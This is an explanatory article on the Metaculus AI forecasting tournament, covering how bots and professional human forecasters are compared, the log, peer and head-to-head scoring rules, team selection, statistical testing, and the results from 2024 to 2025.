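# The Metaculus AI forecasting tournament: scoring bots against professional forecasters

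## How the tournament began in 2024 and how it is run

The Metaculus AI forecasting tournament is a recurring contest in which AI programs predict real events and ten paid human forecasters answer some of the same questions. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, launched it on 8 July 2024 as AI Benchmarking and now calls it FutureEval. Seven seasons have finished, and Metaculus has published a comparison of humans and programs for six of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the human team led in all six, though its lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 season.

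A forecasting question asks about something that has not happened yet and states how the answer will be decided. Once the outcome is known, Metaculus "resolves" the question by recording the answer and scoring the forecasts. If the wording turns out to be ambiguous, Metaculus annuls the question and nobody gets a score.

Questions come in three main types, and Metaculus gives an example of each from Spring 2026. A binary question has a yes-or-no answer, and the forecaster gives a single probability. One asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, and it was. For a numeric question, the forecaster spreads probability over a range of values. One asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, which was $4.103 a gallon. For a multiple-choice question, the forecaster divides 100% among listed options. One asked where March 2026 would rank in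 the global temperature rankings of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The options were warmest, second or third, fourth to tenth, and lower, and the answer was second or third.

The programs, called bots, each use one or more large language models to research a question and submit a forecast without human help. Students, hobbyists and companies write them. The human forecasters are Metaculus Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom Metaculus picks for an excellent track record on the platform and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly. Metaculus also enters simple bots of its own, the Metac Bots, mainly to compare language models.

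### Why the questions had to be live

In *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, Metaculus wrote that AI forecasts were much less accurate than human ones in mid-2024 but that the gap was narrowing, and it wanted to know how fast. It considered forecasting a good test of AI because it requires several abilities and the judgment to apply them. Also, because nobody knows the answers yet, a developer can't easily train a model to do well only on the test.

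The second point was the important one because much of the existing evidence came from backtests. In a backtest, a researcher gives a model questions that have already resolved, asks it to forecast as if from an earlier date, and compares its probabilities with what happened. Backtests are quick and inexpensive, and old questions are plentiful, but the answers can leak. If the model's training data run past the date of the event, the answer may be in them. If the model can search the web, it may find an article written after the event or an older page updated since. Either way, the score mixes knowledge of the outcome with forecasting ability, and the researcher cannot cleanly separate the two.

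The dispute sharpened during the first season. The political forecaster Nate Silver had doubted that AI would soon replace human forecasters, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, replied by announcing a "superhuman AI forecasting bot". Metaculus sided with Silver, noting that critics had strongly contested the method behind the claim. As late as May 2026, Metaculus maintained in *FutureEval* (2026) that every outside claim of bots matching the best humans rested on backtests, and that no one had reproduced such a result on live questions.

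Bots cannot find the answers to live questions in their training data or search results, because the outcomes do not exist yet when the forecasts come in. Metaculus also writes or selects new questions every season, so developers cannot tune their models to a fixed set of questions, as they can with AI benchmarks that never change.

Even on a live question, a bot could copy somebody else's forecast. To make this harder, Metaculus favoured questions that other sites did not carry and hid forecasts while a question was open. Some of the 2024 questions also appeared in the Quarterly Cup, a contest for Metaculus's human users. Metaculus ran the bot version of these questions before it revealed the Community Prediction, its combined forecast from all users.

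A live season takes months and yields about a hundred questions for comparing bots with humans, whereas a backtest can cover thousands of questions in an afternoon.

### One question from opening to resolution

According to Metaculus, the bots received a new batch of questions each week in Spring 2026. Metaculus drew a random sample from each upcoming batch for the Pros, with some constraints to spread out their work. Over the season, the Pros' sample came to about a third of the questions.

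The Pros get each question first, in a private project that the bots cannot access. They have three days to forecast, during which they can see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, so a Pro who has found a useful price series can share it with the other nine.

The question opens in the bot tournament for the last hour and a half of those three days. Each bot fetches the text through the site's programming interface (API), does the research its maker has programmed, and sends back a probability distribution over possible prices. It must also post a comment with its reasoning. The rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) allow no human in the loop. Metaculus keeps the Pros and the bots from seeing each other's forecasts.

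Then the question closes for everyone, and only the forecasts standing at that moment count. The next bot question opens half an hour later. A new one launches every two hours, day and night, a pace that would exhaust human forecasters. Metaculus resolves the gasoline question and computes the scores once the official April figure comes out.

That season Metaculus asked the bots 327 questions and annulled 30, which left 297. It gave the Pros 100 questions and dropped one because of an ambiguity. Of the 99 shared questions, 63 were binary, 27 numeric and 9 multiple choice. Metaculus uses the questions that only the bots answered to pick the ten bots whose combined forecast it compares with the Pros'.

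Bot makers may change their bots during a season, for instance by switching to a newer model. Each user can enter one bot for prizes, and must share its code or a description of how it works and let Metaculus staff inspect the code. AI companies donate credits for running the models, so cost need not keep anyone out. OpenAI and Anthropic have donated since the first season, and Metaculus (2026) also lists Google as a donor for Summer 2026.

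### The seasons and what changed between them

For the first season, Metaculus planned to launch five to ten questions a day, each open to bots for 24 hours. All of the questions were binary. Metaculus replaced numeric questions with sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether US GDP would be above 2% and whether it would be above 4%. It said that it wanted to test the bots' reasoning, and that the API for numeric forecasts was still too complicated for that. It added numeric and multiple-choice questions in Q1 2025. By Q2 2025, bots had two hours to forecast on each question, while the Pros had two days.

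The number of bots grew from 55 in the first season to 96 in the fourth, according to Metaculus, and reached 274 in Summer 2026, according to Wilson. The bot counts below include the Metac Bots.

| Season | Bots | All questions | Questions for the Pros | Types | Prize pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | over 300 | 100 (planned) | binary | $30,000 |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | 250–500 (planned) | Pros took part | binary | $30,000 |
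| Q1 2025 | 45 | 250–500 (planned) | Pros took part | all three | $30,000 |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | 348 | 96, of which 93 usable | all three | $30,000 |
| Fall 2025 | 134 | 300–500 (planned) | no comparison published | all three | $50,000 |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | 327, of which 297 scored | 100, of which 99 scored | all three | $50,000 |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | 300–500 (planned) | Pros took part | all three | $50,000 |

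The number of bots in the Spring 2026 tournament is slightly uncertain. Metaculus reports a total of 173, but its counts of 111 bots from outside makers and 65 of its own add up to 176.

After Q2 2025, Metaculus replaced the quarterly rounds with three longer seasons a year, timed to match the Metaculus Cup, its main tournament for human users. The prize pool rose from $30,000 to $50,000 a season. Metaculus now also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments in which software writes and resolves the questions. Each tournament has about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. MiniBench gives bot makers quick feedback and is not part of the comparison with the Pros. In February 2026, Metaculus introduced the name FutureEval for the whole programme, which covers the bot tournaments, the human baselines, and a leaderboard of language models. It has since applied the name to earlier seasons.

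The published results suggest that the Pros did not forecast in Fall 2025, although Metaculus's general description of FutureEval presents them as one of two human baselines "each season". In May 2026, months after most of the Fall questions were due to resolve, Metaculus still counted only four tournaments with a Pro comparison, all of them quarterly. Its Spring 2026 analysis measures the bots' progress from Q2 2025 rather than Fall 2025, and Wilson's list of the six comparisons also omits Fall 2025.

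In Fall 2025, the bots were most likely compared with the Community Prediction instead of a Pro team. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, from late 2025, said the new four-month format would take most questions from the site's regular feed so that the bots could be compared with the Community Prediction. This leaves a gap of more than half a year between the Q2 2025 comparison with Pros and the next one, in Spring 2026, during which both the models and the software around them changed.

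### How a Metac Bot works

Before the first season, Metaculus published a template bot for newcomers to build on. The bot fetched current information from Perplexity, an AI search service, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4o in a single prompt that asked for a probability. The Metac Bots, which numbered 42 in Q2 2025 and 65 in Spring 2026, are still close to that design.

A typical Metac Bot first searches for recent news on the question, usually through a service called AskNews. It puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, along with the question, its background, the exact resolution criteria and today's date, which the model has no other way of getting. The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview. For a binary question, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that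 ends in Yes. Before the model gives a number, the prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. This is sensible advice for a tournament in which 67% of the binary questions resolved No in Spring 2026, and 80% in Q2 2025. The bot runs the prompt five times and submits one aggregate of the answers, which evens out some of the variation between runs.

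Many outside entrants use far more elaborate scaffolding than Metaculus's own Metac Bots. Scaffolding is the software around a model that turns its output into a forecast, using searches, prompts, repeated runs and corrections. When an outside bot does well, it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the model and how much from the scaffolding. Metaculus keeps the scaffolding constant for the Metac Bots. Two of them that share a prompt and a news source and answer the same questions differ only in the model, so a gap between their scores that is too large for chance is evidence of a difference between the models. Metaculus also leaves its own bots unchanged for the whole season.

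Metaculus uses the same method to test other parts of a bot's design. In Spring 2026 it ran eleven bots on one model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups, including one with no research. It also ran eight pairs of bots in which both bots used the same model, one at the standard setting and the other at a setting with more reasoning.

The control is imperfect because one prompt may suit some models better than others, as Metaculus concedes, and because a Metac Bot can miss questions when a provider has an outage or the model formats its answer badly. Metaculus also reports errors in Q2 2025, when two bots on different settings of OpenAI's o3-mini shared an account and the prompt left out the permitted range for numeric questions. As a result of the missing range, the site rejected some forecasts that fell outside it.

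Comparisons across seasons are even less reliable. The GPT-4o bot has competed since the first season, but it is not a constant baseline for measuring how the other bots have changed. It switched from Perplexity to AskNews in Q4 2024, its prompt changed slightly in Q1 2025, and OpenAI adjusted its underlying model during that time.

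## The scoring rules and what they can and cannot detect

Every score in the tournament is calculated from the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If a bot forecasts 80% on a binary question, this probability is 80% if the answer is Yes and 20% if it is No. The logarithmic (log) score is the natural logarithm (ln) of this probability. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else: −0.22 for 80%, −0.69 for 50%, and −4.6 for 1%.

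The log score that Metaculus uses is "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. A simpler rule, using the probability given to the actual outcome as the score, would reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die, which has a chance of about 17%. Under the simpler rule, a forecaster who said 17% would average 0.72 and one who said 5% would average 0.80. Under the log score, the first would average −0.45 and the second −0.54.

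In an essay on its choice of scores, Metaculus explains that it preferred the log score to the Brier score, which is also proper but uses squared errors, because the log score is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%. The log score therefore penalizes overconfidence heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to a forecaster's log score if the forecaster is right and subtracts 2.3 if not. Metaculus limits binary forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so nobody can lose an infinite amount.

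### From the log score to the head-to-head score

A log score is hard to interpret alone, because anyone can score well on an easy question. The peer score adjusts for difficulty by comparing forecasters who answered the same question:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average of the other forecasters' log scores)

Suppose three bots forecast 80%, 60% and 30% on one question.

| Forecast | Log score if Yes | Peer score if Yes | Peer score if No |
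|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.22 | +63 | −97 |
| 60% | −0.51 | +20 | +7 |
| 30% | −1.20 | −84 | +91 |

On a Yes, the first bot's log score of −0.22 is 0.63 better than the others' average of −0.86. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero, apart from rounding. A peer score depends on how well the other forecasters do, so an average of +10 against weak bots is a smaller achievement than +10 against strong ones. Peer scores from different seasons are therefore not directly comparable.

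On the main Metaculus site, a peer score is averaged over the whole time a question is open. The tournament uses the spot peer score, which uses the same formula but counts only the forecast in place when the question closes.

The head-to-head score is a spot peer score with two participants, here the bot team and the Pro team. With only one opponent, the difference between the log scores becomes the logarithm of a ratio:

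head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. One question in Q4 2024 was whether the lowest temperature in Miami that December would be at least as high as the highest in Anchorage. The bot team, which was a single bot called pgodzinai that season, gave Yes a 12% chance, and the Pros gave it 86%. The answer was Yes, so the score was 100 × ln(0.12 ÷ 0.86), or −196.9.

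Another question was whether Nvidia would have the world's largest market value at the end of 2024. The bot gave 3% and the Pros 72%, and the answer was No. The bot had therefore given the correct answer a probability of 97% and the Pros 28%, which produced a score of +124.3 in the bot's favour. But the bot had reached its 3% by mistakenly putting Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when the true figure was about $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the better analysis but scored worse, so a single score is weak evidence of skill.

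Average scores are easier to interpret as ratios of probabilities. On binary questions, an average of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, taking the geometric mean over all questions. An average of −1.25 means about 1% less. For example, suppose every question has a 50% chance of resolving Yes and the Pros always forecast 50%. A bot that randomly forecasts 20% or 80% would average about −22 against them, and one that randomly forecasts 42% or 58% would average about −1.3.

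### Scores on numeric questions

To score a numeric question, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. A flat curve over the whole range has height 1. Metaculus adds a uniform layer of 0.01 to every curve to prevent extreme losses and limits the height to about 35. If the true value falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the question like a binary one, using the probability that the forecaster placed beyond that end of the range.

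The score depends only on the height of the forecast's probability curve at the true value. A forecast with a sharp peak just beside the answer can score as badly as one whose peak is far away. Metaculus considered scores that would give credit for near misses, but its users were split and it kept the existing method.

Metaculus also appears to halve peer scores on numeric questions. The general formula for the peer score has no divisor of 2, but the published limits imply one. Without one, a ratio of 35 to 0.01 would give 816 points, and Metaculus lists a maximum of 408. An April 2024 copy of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that Metaculus also halved numeric Baseline scores, which compare a forecaster with a flat guess, so that numeric and binary questions would have similar averages. If Metaculus halves head-to-head scores too, then −20 on numeric questions means that the bots' curves were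 about a third lower at the true value, compared with a shortfall of 18% on binary questions.

### Why bots are ranked by total score, and how questions are weighted

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their spot peer scores, and a bot gets 0 for any question it misses. When Metaculus tried ranking its human users by average score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, nearly all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Using the sum makes it hard to win through a short run of luck. In Spring 2026, a bot called futuresearch had an average score good enough for the top five, but it had answered only 51 questions, so it ranked 41st. Using the sum also penalizes good bots for breaking down or joining late.

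Related questions cause another problem. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. If the strain spread, many of the answers would be Yes, and if it did not, most would be No. Counting these as 15 independent tests would exaggerate how much they reveal about skill. For a group of N logically related questions, Metaculus therefore gave each question this weight:

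weight = log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

A stand-alone question has a weight of 1. Each question in a group of three has a weight of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A group of six has a total weight of about 2.4, and a group of 64 about 6. When Metaculus repeated a question, the second version had a weight of ½ and the third ⅓. It used its judgment to weight questions that were merely similar, such as those on the favourability ratings of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. About 40% of the questions in the first season had full weight, and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

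On the leaderboard of 22 September 2024, the weights lifted the Metac Bot running GPT-4o from 13th to 6th, partly because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms. Another bot, which had answered more than 100 questions, fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus took such large moves as a sign of how noisy the rankings still were.

By Q2 2025 Metaculus gave every question in the Pro comparison a weight of 1 and reduced the weights of only some questions that bots alone answered. Those weights can affect which bots make the team, but probably not by much. When Metaculus removed them in a check on Spring 2026, the same ten bots qualified. Weights also matter less now that one numeric question can replace several yes-or-no questions. Still, if some of the Pros' questions are related, the published margins of error are too narrow by an unknown amount.

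### Choosing and combining the teams

With enough bots, one will do well by luck, so the simplest comparison, between the Pros and the best-performing bot, can mislead. Metaculus compares this to tossing 100 fair coins five times each, where about three will land heads every time. Likewise, if 200 bots were exactly as good as the Pros, a standard test would wrongly show about five of them to be significantly better.

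Naming a single winner can be misleading. In an early table from the first season, a Metac Bot running Anthropic's Claude ranked 40th among the bots but first in head-to-head scores against the Pros. The bot had lost 383 points by giving a 1% chance to the song "Rockstar" winning a music award, which it won. The Pros had not answered that question, so the loss did not count in the head-to-head table.

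Metaculus avoids this problem by making one main comparison, between two teams, and choosing the bot team on questions the Pros did not answer. Luck on those questions may get a bot into the team, but it does not help the team against the Pros. In Spring 2026, two bots from the overall top ten, cassi and jonahSingerbot, missed the team because selection excluded the Pros' questions. Cassi had the fourth-highest total of any bot on the Pros' questions, so adding it afterwards would have used hindsight to strengthen the team.

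Metaculus has changed how it picks the team. In 2024 it first listed the ten bots whose scores were most reliably above average. It then tried teams of different sizes on the bot-only questions and kept the one with the most accurate combined forecast. The team had nine bots in Q3 but only one in Q4, when pgodzinai alone scored 29.0 on the Baseline scale and the top two together scored 28.4. Because of this 0.6-point difference, a single bot faced the combined forecast of ten people. Since Q1 2025 the team has been the ten bots with the highest total scores on the bot-only questions.

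The new rule is more stable, and the exact team size matters little. In Spring 2026, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well against the Pros. Selecting the best bots does matter, though. In Summer 2026, the top ten scored −0.26 against the Pros, while Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Metaculus combines each team's forecasts in the same way for bots and Pros. For a binary question it takes the median. For a multiple-choice question it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so medians of 40%, 30% and 20% become about 44%, 33% and 22%. For a numeric question it averages the members' probability curves. One wild forecast usually has little effect on a median, but in a team of ten it makes up a tenth of the average curve. This can help when the outlier is right, because the team's curve then still puts some probability on the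 true value. If a member misses a question, Metaculus combines the others' forecasts.

### How large a gap the comparison can detect

Metaculus uses a paired t-test to judge whether a lead could be due to chance. The test compares the average head-to-head score per question with how much those scores vary. Both teams answer the same questions, so a question that is hard for everyone does not distort the result. In 2024 Metaculus used the sum of the weights as the number of questions, which widened the margins of error. In Q4 2024, for example, the Pros' 122 questions counted as 96.

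The t-test assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Head-to-head scores are fairly symmetrical, but extreme values like −196.9 are much more common than in a bell curve. Metaculus checked the early results with a bootstrap, which draws thousands of random samples from the scores and measures how much the average varies between them. The t-test found eight bots significantly worse than the Pros, and the bootstrap found nine. The bootstrap was unreliable with very few questions. For a bot with a weighted total of only five questions, it gave a range of −4 to 10, compared with −115 to 130 from the t-test. Metaculus chose the t-test as the more cautious method.

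Extreme values remain a problem in small groups of questions. In Q2 2025, Metaculus gave no margin of error for the 21 numeric questions because their scores failed a test for a bell-curve distribution. Metaculus also advises against relying on comparisons between question types.

The published confidence intervals also show how small a lead the tournament can detect. In Q2 2025 the 95% interval extended 8.6 points on either side of the average, which implies a standard deviation of about 42 points in scores on individual questions. In Spring 2026 it extended 3.6 points, implying a standard deviation of about 18. With a standard deviation of 18, a season of 99 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5 points. Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions, or some 17 seasons, to have the same chance of detecting a gap of 1.25 points.

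A non-significant result therefore does not show that bots and Pros are equally good. The Spring 2026 interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with either a clear human advantage or a modest bot advantage.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the teams were equally skilled. In 2024, Metaculus reported two-sided p-values, which count a large lead for either team as extreme. For Spring 2026 it reported a one-sided value of 0.247, which counts only a lead for the Pros. The two-sided equivalent is about 0.49, which can be compared with the two-sided 0.935 that Wilson reports for Summer 2026.

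Metaculus published its method before the first season's results were known, so that it could not pick whichever analysis gave the answer it wanted. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes the method as essentially unchanged over the first four seasons. That is fair for the head-to-head score, but the team rule and the question weights changed, so small differences between seasons may reflect those changes as well as the forecasters.

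### Advantages on each side

The bots forecast at the end of the Pros' three-day forecasting period, so they may have more recent news. Pros can update their forecasts until the question closes, but a Pro who forecasts on the first day and does not return is at a disadvantage.

In most other respects the Pros have better conditions, with more time and the chance to confer. This is partly deliberate, since Metaculus pays them to provide the best possible human benchmark. The tournament therefore compares bots with a well-organised human team, and it cannot show how ten people working separately would do.

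The Pros may also use AI tools, so the benchmark is not purely human. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24–28%. It is unclear how much such tools help the Pros. The Pros Metaculus asked in 2025 said that learning to work together and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools had. If AI does make the Pros better, bots can improve from season to season without closing the gap.

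A bot that searches the web may find betting odds on a similar event and so borrow people's judgment. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, has raised this concern about ForecastBench, another test of AI forecasting. *Not So Fast*, published by the company, cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench and the market prices the model was given. Metaculus reduces the risk by preferring questions that other sites do not carry. The Pros can look up odds too, so the concern is less about fairness than about how much of a bot's forecast is its own.

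Numeric questions favour bots in one way: the site rejects a forecast that puts almost no probability inside the question's range, so a bot can escape the penalty for its worst mistakes. Metaculus replies that its website does not let humans submit such forecasts either. These mistakes are also most common among bots with weaker models, which are unlikely to make the bot team.

The other weakness involves questions whose answers can only be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus delivers in a month. Some bot makers put all the probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers and none in between. This raises the curve at the true value without making the forecast any better informed. Doubling the height adds 69 points, or about 35 if Metaculus halves the score. Bots can submit such a "porcupine" curve through the API, while humans have to draw theirs on a screen. When Metaculus discovers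 the problem, it converts the question to a discrete format that scores the probability of each whole number, which removes the advantage. Any question it overlooks still favours the bots, and numeric questions were the only type on which they outscored the Pros in Spring 2026.

All the questions are also short-term, because each season's results have to come in within months. The Spring 2026 questions opened between January and mid-April and concerned events up to the end of May. The tournament therefore does not test forecasts a year ahead, and Metaculus acknowledged in 2024 that its method does not show whether the best forecasters on one-year questions deserve trust on 100-year ones.

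## July 2024 to June 2025: the Pros stay ahead

The Pro team beat the bot team in all four seasons of the tournament's first year. Its lead was statistically significant in every season except Q4 2024.

| Season | Bot team | Shared questions | Head-to-head score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 bots | 113 (weighted) | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 (two-sided) |
| Q4 2024 | 1 bot | 122 (96 after weighting) | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 (two-sided) |
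| Q1 2025 | 10 bots | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 (two-sided) |
| Q2 2025 | 10 bots | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |

*Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) reported the first result, a score of −11.3, in October 2024. The score means that the bots gave the actual outcomes about 11% less probability than the Pros did. Liptay gives an example of errors that would produce it. If every event had a true chance of 10%, a forecaster who randomly said either 1.4% or 30% would average −11.3 against a perfect one. Metaculus later found that, under its own rule, the bot team that season should have had ten members instead of nine, but the mistake made no material difference.

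Individual bots did no better than the teams. In 2024, Metaculus compared the Pros' median forecast with every bot that answered more than half of the shared questions. The median beat all 34 bots in Q3 and all 32 in Q4, and all but three of the wins in each quarter were statistically significant. This comparison favours the Pros, because the median of ten good forecasters is usually more accurate than most of the ten.

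In 2025, Metaculus ranked individual Pros and bots together on the shared questions, and the Pros took the first ten places in both seasons. The ranking used total scores, which put bots that answered fewer questions at a disadvantage. In Q1, according to Metaculus, some of these bots had average scores good enough for ninth place. On the 48 binary questions alone, one of the Metac Bots came sixth.

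The bots were closer to ordinary Metaculus users than to the Pros. In Q1 2025, the combined forecast of everyone in the Quarterly Cup beat a team of ten bots by 4.8 points, though the comparison covered only 27 questions. Metaculus also entered two of its own bots in the cup, and the one running OpenAI's o1 came 25th out of 617. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* warns against concluding that the bot forecast better than 95% of people. A bot can automatically answer every question and update its forecasts, which earns points, while some of the humans answered only one question. A single question had also lifted the bot from 34th place to 25th.

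### What the bots got wrong

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The bot team was not well calibrated in Q3 2024 because it overestimated how likely events were. When it forecast 29%, the event happened only 12% of the time. The Pros were reasonably well calibrated, although the highest fifth of their forecasts averaged 83% and those events happened 72% of the time. Liptay thought the bots' bias would be easy to fix, for instance by lowering every 30% forecast to 20%.

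In Q4 the bot team was well calibrated too, but that season it consisted of one bot, pgodzinai. Its maker, the software engineer Phil Godzin, had told the models in the prompt that they had been overconfident in the past and that about 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes. The change from Q3 may therefore be due more to his prompt than to a general improvement in bots.

A forecaster who knows only that 35% of questions resolve Yes can be perfectly calibrated by saying 35% every time, so calibration alone does not show whether a forecaster can distinguish events that will happen from those that will not. Discrimination measures that ability. Metaculus calculates it as the average forecast on questions that resolved Yes minus the average on questions that resolved No. Someone who always says 35% scores 0, and a perfect forecaster scores 100 percentage points.

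The Pros were well ahead on this measure, with 36 points to the bots' 21 in Q3 and 44 to 26 in Q4. On the Q4 questions that resolved Yes, pgodzinai's forecasts averaged 50% and were spread almost evenly from low to high. The Pros also made more extreme forecasts. Their lowest fifth averaged 2% and their highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for pgodzinai. Since both sides were well calibrated, Metaculus attributed the Pros' lead in Q4 to discrimination.

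Later evidence also suggests that calibration was a minor problem. Metaculus retroactively recalibrated the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, using a formula that shifts all of a bot's probabilities in a consistent way. This improved the Brier score, the average squared error, by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. These gains are small, since a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

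The bots also gave inconsistent probabilities on related questions. In Q3, Metaculus asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion on 29 September, whether it would be above $2 trillion, and whether it would be between the two. The probability of the first must equal the sum of the other two. On sets of questions like this, the Pros' probabilities for the parts added up to 1.02 times their probability for the whole on average, compared with 1.24 times for the bot team. Most individual bots were considerably worse. When Metaculus split a multiple-choice question into yes-or-no questions, the bots' probabilities often added up to more than 150%. Godzin suspected that much of pgodzinai's success in Q4 came from fixing this problem. The bot first used a model to group related questions and then forecast each group together.

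The Pros generally had better information as well. Metaculus illustrates this with pgodzinai's lucky error about Nvidia's market value. The bots also got lucky despite having worse information when asked whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of the Q1 2025 Quarterly Cup. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports that the Pros knew the two bots were ranked 277th and 299th and forecast 0.7%. The bots did not find these rankings and forecast 81%, partly because of optimism about AI progress. The answer was Yes because the o1 bot finished 25th.

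Such cases make it risky to judge either side by its most extreme scores. On its five worst questions in Q4, pgodzinai gave probabilities of 23% or less to events that all happened. Metaculus calculated that if these forecasts had been right, the chance of all five events happening was less than one in 1,000. But Metaculus had picked the questions because the bot did badly on them. The same calculation makes the Pros look bad on pgodzinai's five best questions. The Pros gave between 62% and 91% to events that did not happen, and by their forecasts the chance of five misses was about one in 2,000.

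### The dispute over "Bots Are Closing The Gap"

Metaculus published the Q4 results in February 2025 under the headline "Bots Are Closing The Gap". The headline was based on a change in the head-to-head score from −11.3 to −8.9, which Metaculus said in the same post was not statistically significant.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the headline and the phrase "not with statistical significance" had at first given the impression that bots were almost as good as Pros. A study with a single question would also have shown no significant difference, and would have revealed almost nothing about skill. Another reader asked Metaculus to lead with the size of the difference and suggested the discrimination charts, which show it more vividly.

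Molly Hickman, who wrote the post with Liptay, agreed that the title was "a bit dramatic" but still found a score of −8.9 impressive for a bot. She also described both seasons' results as null. The Pros' lead in Q3 was in fact statistically significant, though the Q4 result and the change between the seasons were not.

The readers had the stronger case, because the improvement was 2.4 points and, given the margins of error, two seasons would have to differ by about 14 points for the change to be significant. Meanwhile, the gap in discrimination had grown from 15 points to 18. Metaculus headlined its next set of results "Human Pros Crush Bots".

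### Why the scores fell while the models improved

The bots scored worse in both 2025 seasons than in either season of 2024, although their makers had newer models. One explanation is that the tournament added multiple-choice and numeric questions in Q1 2025. The bots did especially badly on the multiple-choice ones.

| Season | Binary | Multiple choice | Numeric | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | none | none | −11.3 |
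| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | none | none | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 | −37.5 | −8.7 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 | −32.9 | −23.2 | −20.03 |

The multiple-choice questions explain the Q1 result well. Without them, the bots would have scored about −10, in line with 2024. They explain only part of the Q2 result. Without them, the score would still have been about −17, and the binary score alone was the lowest of the four seasons. The samples are small, with 24 multiple-choice questions in Q1 and 17 in Q2.

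Some of the trouble with the new formats was technical. One bot maker told Metaculus that about 30% of the bot's individual runs on numeric and multiple-choice questions had failed, usually because the model's output broke the formatting rules. Another bot suffered its biggest loss on a numeric question because it mishandled figures in millions.

A second explanation is that the Pros improved as they learned to work together. This would fit the falling scores on binary questions, but a head-to-head score cannot show whether the Pros got better or the bots got worse.

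The choice of questions for the Pros may also have affected the results. Metaculus favoured slightly harder and more uncertain questions in Q4 2024, picked a varied set by hand in Q1 2025 and switched to random sampling in Q2.

The simplest explanation for the differences between seasons is noise. The largest difference, 11 points between Q4 2024 and Q2 2025, is not statistically significant, and a constant true score of −15 lies inside all four confidence intervals. The first year therefore provides strong evidence that the Pros were better, but almost no evidence about whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

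Metaculus also treated the Metac Bot running GPT-4o as a control to see whether the other bots had improved. If a bot stays the same while its rank falls, the others must be getting better. The GPT-4o bot placed 4th of 55 in Q3 2024, 17th of 44 in Q4, 44th of 45 in Q1 2025 and 82nd of 96 in Q2.

Metaculus lists several reasons for caution. New entrants start with 0 points, in the middle of the leaderboard, so late arrivals can push down a bot with a negative score. Bots that do badly may also drop out, and the GPT-4o bot did not stay exactly the same. A second control, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a much more erratic record. It placed 13th of 55, 42nd of 44, 34th of 45 and 54th of 96, so its rank relative to the size of the field improved during 2025.

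The GPT-4o bot's score also fell, and scores avoid some of the problems with ranks. The bot averaged 1.3 points against the other bots in Q4 and −5.5 in Q1, though the new question types may have contributed to the drop. Metaculus concluded that there was weak evidence of progress on binary questions. Even if the GPT-4o bot were a perfect control, its fall would show only that the average bot had improved. By Q2, 42 of the 96 bots were Metaculus's own, many running newer models, and their arrival could lower GPT-4o's rank without bringing the best ten bots any closer to the Pros.

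### Whether the model or the scaffolding mattered more

In the first season, Metaculus ran the same simple prompt on three models. The GPT-4o bot finished near the top, ahead of many entries that used several AI agents or long chains of prompts. This result surprised Liptay. The GPT-3.5 bot finished last of 55, and would have scored better by forecasting 50% on every question. In Q4, Metaculus compared four bots that differed only in the model they used, and their scores ranged from 6.6 points for OpenAI's o1-preview to −9.9 for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

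The simple bots did even better in 2025. The one running o1 won the Q1 tournament, and the one running OpenAI's o3 came second in Q2. Metaculus concluded from such results that the model mattered most and that scaffolding helped slightly. One entrant quit after nine months of work because they had decided that a one-line prompt to the latest model did better.

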